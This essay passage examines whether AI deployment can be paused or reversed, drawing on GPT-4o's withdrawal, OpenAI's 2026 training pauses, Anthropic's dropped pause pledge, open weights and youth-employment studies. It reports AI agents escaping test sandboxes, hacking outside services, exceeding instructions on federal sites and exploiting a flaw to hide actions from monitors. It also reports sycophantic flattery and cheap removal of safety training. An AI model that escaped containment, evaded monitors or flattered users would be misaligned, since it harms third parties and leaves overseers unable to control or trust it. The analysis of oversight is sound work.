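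OpenAI went further on 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch. Its *People must remain in control of the future* argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. OpenAI thinks the most promising basis for the thresholds is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Altman has said that treating the next four years like the last four would be "very bad", according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The proposal moves some of the judging from after a release to before it, but perplexity cannot show how a society changes once people depend on the model.

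### The GPT-4o episodes

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and finished in about a day. It took about three days to judge the update, and OpenAI could have reversed it for far longer than that, because the update was so recent that nobody had built anything on it.

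OpenAI's own review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains why the company released the update. Automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its manner was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test and trial results. It later suspected that newly added training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the checks on flattery. User approval was poor evidence here because people tend to like flattery while they are receiving it.

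On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many users protested, including some who had come to treat the older model as a companion. Within days OpenAI reversed the removal for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day.

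Removing GPT-4o became less disruptive during those six months because newer models drew most of its users away, whereas entrenchment usually makes a technology harder to remove over time. Removal still affected several hundred thousand people, since that is 0.1% of several hundred million. But at each point users could switch to another model from the same company and do almost everything they had done with the old one. The episodes show that a company can easily withdraw one version of a product, but they provide little evidence about how hard it would be to withdraw the product altogether.

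### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, some AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped the environment where OpenAI was testing them. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then resumed them one by one as it secured them. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI admitted "great cost and delays" to its research, and Business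 Today reports that the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security.

One of the new rules resembles the stopping rules that a council might set before its first stage. Automated monitors look for signs that a model is stealing data or attacking safeguards. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing used by whatever is monitored. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff can judge an alert this quickly because a break-in happens at a definite moment and leaves traces in a log.

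A second pause followed in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause instead to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their own restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and barred its models in training from the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, less than a week after the announcement. The company expects to have to "hit pause" again.

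OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". The company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. Cancelling a model that no customer has used delays its maker and perhaps loses it market share, but nobody else has to change anything.

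These pauses are evidence that a developer will stop when it sees danger. But they stopped only the next stage, since customers kept the models they already had, and they could not undo what the agents had done. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A stopping rule with a 30-minute limit is useful only if the monitors raise the alarm, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

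### A pledge to pause that did not last

OpenAI chose when to stop and when to resume. In Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, Altman describes future pauses in the same way. He promises to tell investors, if necessary, that the company will act against their financial interest for the good of humanity. This leaves the decision to judgement, with no fixed level of danger at which the company must stop.

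Anthropic, a rival developer, had made a firmer commitment in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, pledging to pause development of more powerful models if its safeguards for them were inadequate. The third version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

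Anthropic argued mainly that if one careful developer stops while its competitors continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. It also argued that telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold was harder than expected, and that no single company could provide some of the strictest safeguards. It has replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

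These are serious reasons, and the old policy did have some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, so the argument from competition could have been made then too. Keeping the pledge became a greater disadvantage as the race sped up, and Anthropic had the power to rewrite it. A stopping rule protects people least when the body that must stop also writes the rule and can change it. However, this is only one case, and a rule that Anthropic could not revise might have kept a badly designed threshold in force.

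OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 responds to the same difficulty. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI wants shared standards so that more cautious developers do not fall behind, and says the September pause brought a real competitive disadvantage. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) explain in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that the EU's AI Act lets public authorities, and not only developers, suspend or end a small trial in a supervised sandbox if it seriously threatens health, safety or rights. These trials happen before a system goes on sale, so they do not test whether an authority could stop a system that millions of people use.

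### Published weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine its output. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone in a day because the weights stayed on its own computers. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy the model and run it for as long as they like.

Staged release offers limited protection. In February 2023 Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models only to researchers who applied. Within about a week someone had posted them publicly, which ended the restricted stage. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can undo this with further training. *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) describes doing this to a later Meta model for less than $200.

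Published weights cannot be recalled, any more than a published weapon recipe can, so the risks have to be judged before release. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. The test is sensible because it imitates what a malicious user would do. But it covers only the dangers the testers had thought of and the training methods they had, and the weights will still be available when better methods exist.

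OpenAI also reported that the model added little to what people could already do with other published models. The comparison is reasonable for any one release, since withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is freely available. But if every developer compares its model only with the last one published, a long series of releases can add up to a large change without any of them seeming to matter. Quinn's self-torturer reached the top of the dial in the same way, by comparing each setting only with the one before it.

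Publishing a model's weights is dangerous because it is permanent, but that permanence also benefits some users. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, people who were attached to the model could have kept it whatever the company decided. A staged release like GPT-2's may offer a compromise. OpenAI could not take back any version once it was published, but the smaller ones gave it nine months of evidence before it published the largest. This worked because OpenAI could still withhold the next version and nobody else published an equivalent first.

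### How fast people adopt AI and how fast anyone learns

By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, so the number doubled about every eight months. American firms have adopted AI more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. That share includes both firms where one clerk drafts letters with AI and firms that have reorganised all their work around it.

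The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain this gap in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing a method from using it in products, and early use by individuals from the much slower process in which organisations adapt their work, training and rules. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and workflows around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

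If they are right, the reversal window for AI as a whole is much longer than the user figures suggest, which weakens the power premise. But slow diffusion also lengthens the judging time, because the effects of reorganising firms appear only afterwards. It also protects some people less than others, since a company that may need ten years to rebuild its operations around AI can stop hiring beginners next month.

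### The dispute over young workers

The best-known evidence that companies have done so is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Software development and customer service ranked high. They then compared employment in higher- and lower-ranked occupations within the same firm, so that trouble affecting the whole firm would largely cancel out.

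From late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. In their August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but estimated that young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

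A relative gap does not show how many jobs were lost. A gap of 19% would result if employment grew by 10% in the less exposed jobs and fell by 11% in the exposed ones, but also if it grew by 23% in the less exposed jobs and stayed flat in the exposed ones.

Two other studies found much smaller effects. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in America's mix of occupations in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with changes after the arrival of computers and the internet. The mix changed only slightly faster after ChatGPT than in those earlier periods, and part of the change began before the release. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. It found no effect on earnings or hours and ruled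 out average effects larger than 1%.

These results do not necessarily conflict with the Stanford estimate. People aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so their losses might barely change the national mix of occupations. The Danish averages mostly describe people who already had jobs, while the Stanford figures could reflect people firms never hired.

Even if the gap is real, AI may not have caused it. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and many software firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. The Stanford team found similar results when it left out technology firms, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, since the same conditions may have hurt other office work. Employers may also have stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to do the work, whether or not it could.

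| Explanation | Where the gap should be largest | What should happen later |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the tasks that firms gave to beginners | Firms that use AI most | The gap persists or widens as AI improves |
| High interest rates and pandemic hiring | Firms that borrowed and hired most | The gap closes as borrowing gets cheaper |
| Employers expect AI to replace beginners | Firms whose managers expect most from AI | The gap closes if AI disappoints them |

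The Federal Reserve cut its main rate by 1.75 percentage points between September 2024 and December 2025, but the estimated gap still grew. That counts somewhat against the second explanation, although hiring may respond slowly to cheaper borrowing. Better data on which firms use AI, and for what, would let researchers distinguish the first explanation from the third.

Four years after ChatGPT's release, economists still disagree about how it affected young workers' employment, one of its most closely studied effects, even in a country with excellent payroll data. Everyone who was between 22 and 25 at the release is now older than that. If AI did keep some of them from getting a first job, a government that acted now could help only the people who came after them.

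### Taking the technology away

Nobody has had to withdraw chatbots from a society that has come to rely on them, but Italy has come closest. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half for the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools that bypass such blocks.

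The quick recovery might mean that programmers could easily do without ChatGPT, or that they soon found a way back to it. In either case, the ban came only four months after the product's release, before many firms or schools had changed how they worked or taught. In January 2025 the Italian authority blocked another chatbot, the Chinese company DeepSeek's, but its users could switch to ChatGPT, so the block was more like the replacement of GPT-4o than the removal of a technology. Withdrawing every chatbot at once from offices that have stopped training people to work without them would be much harder, and nobody has measured how much disruption it would cause.
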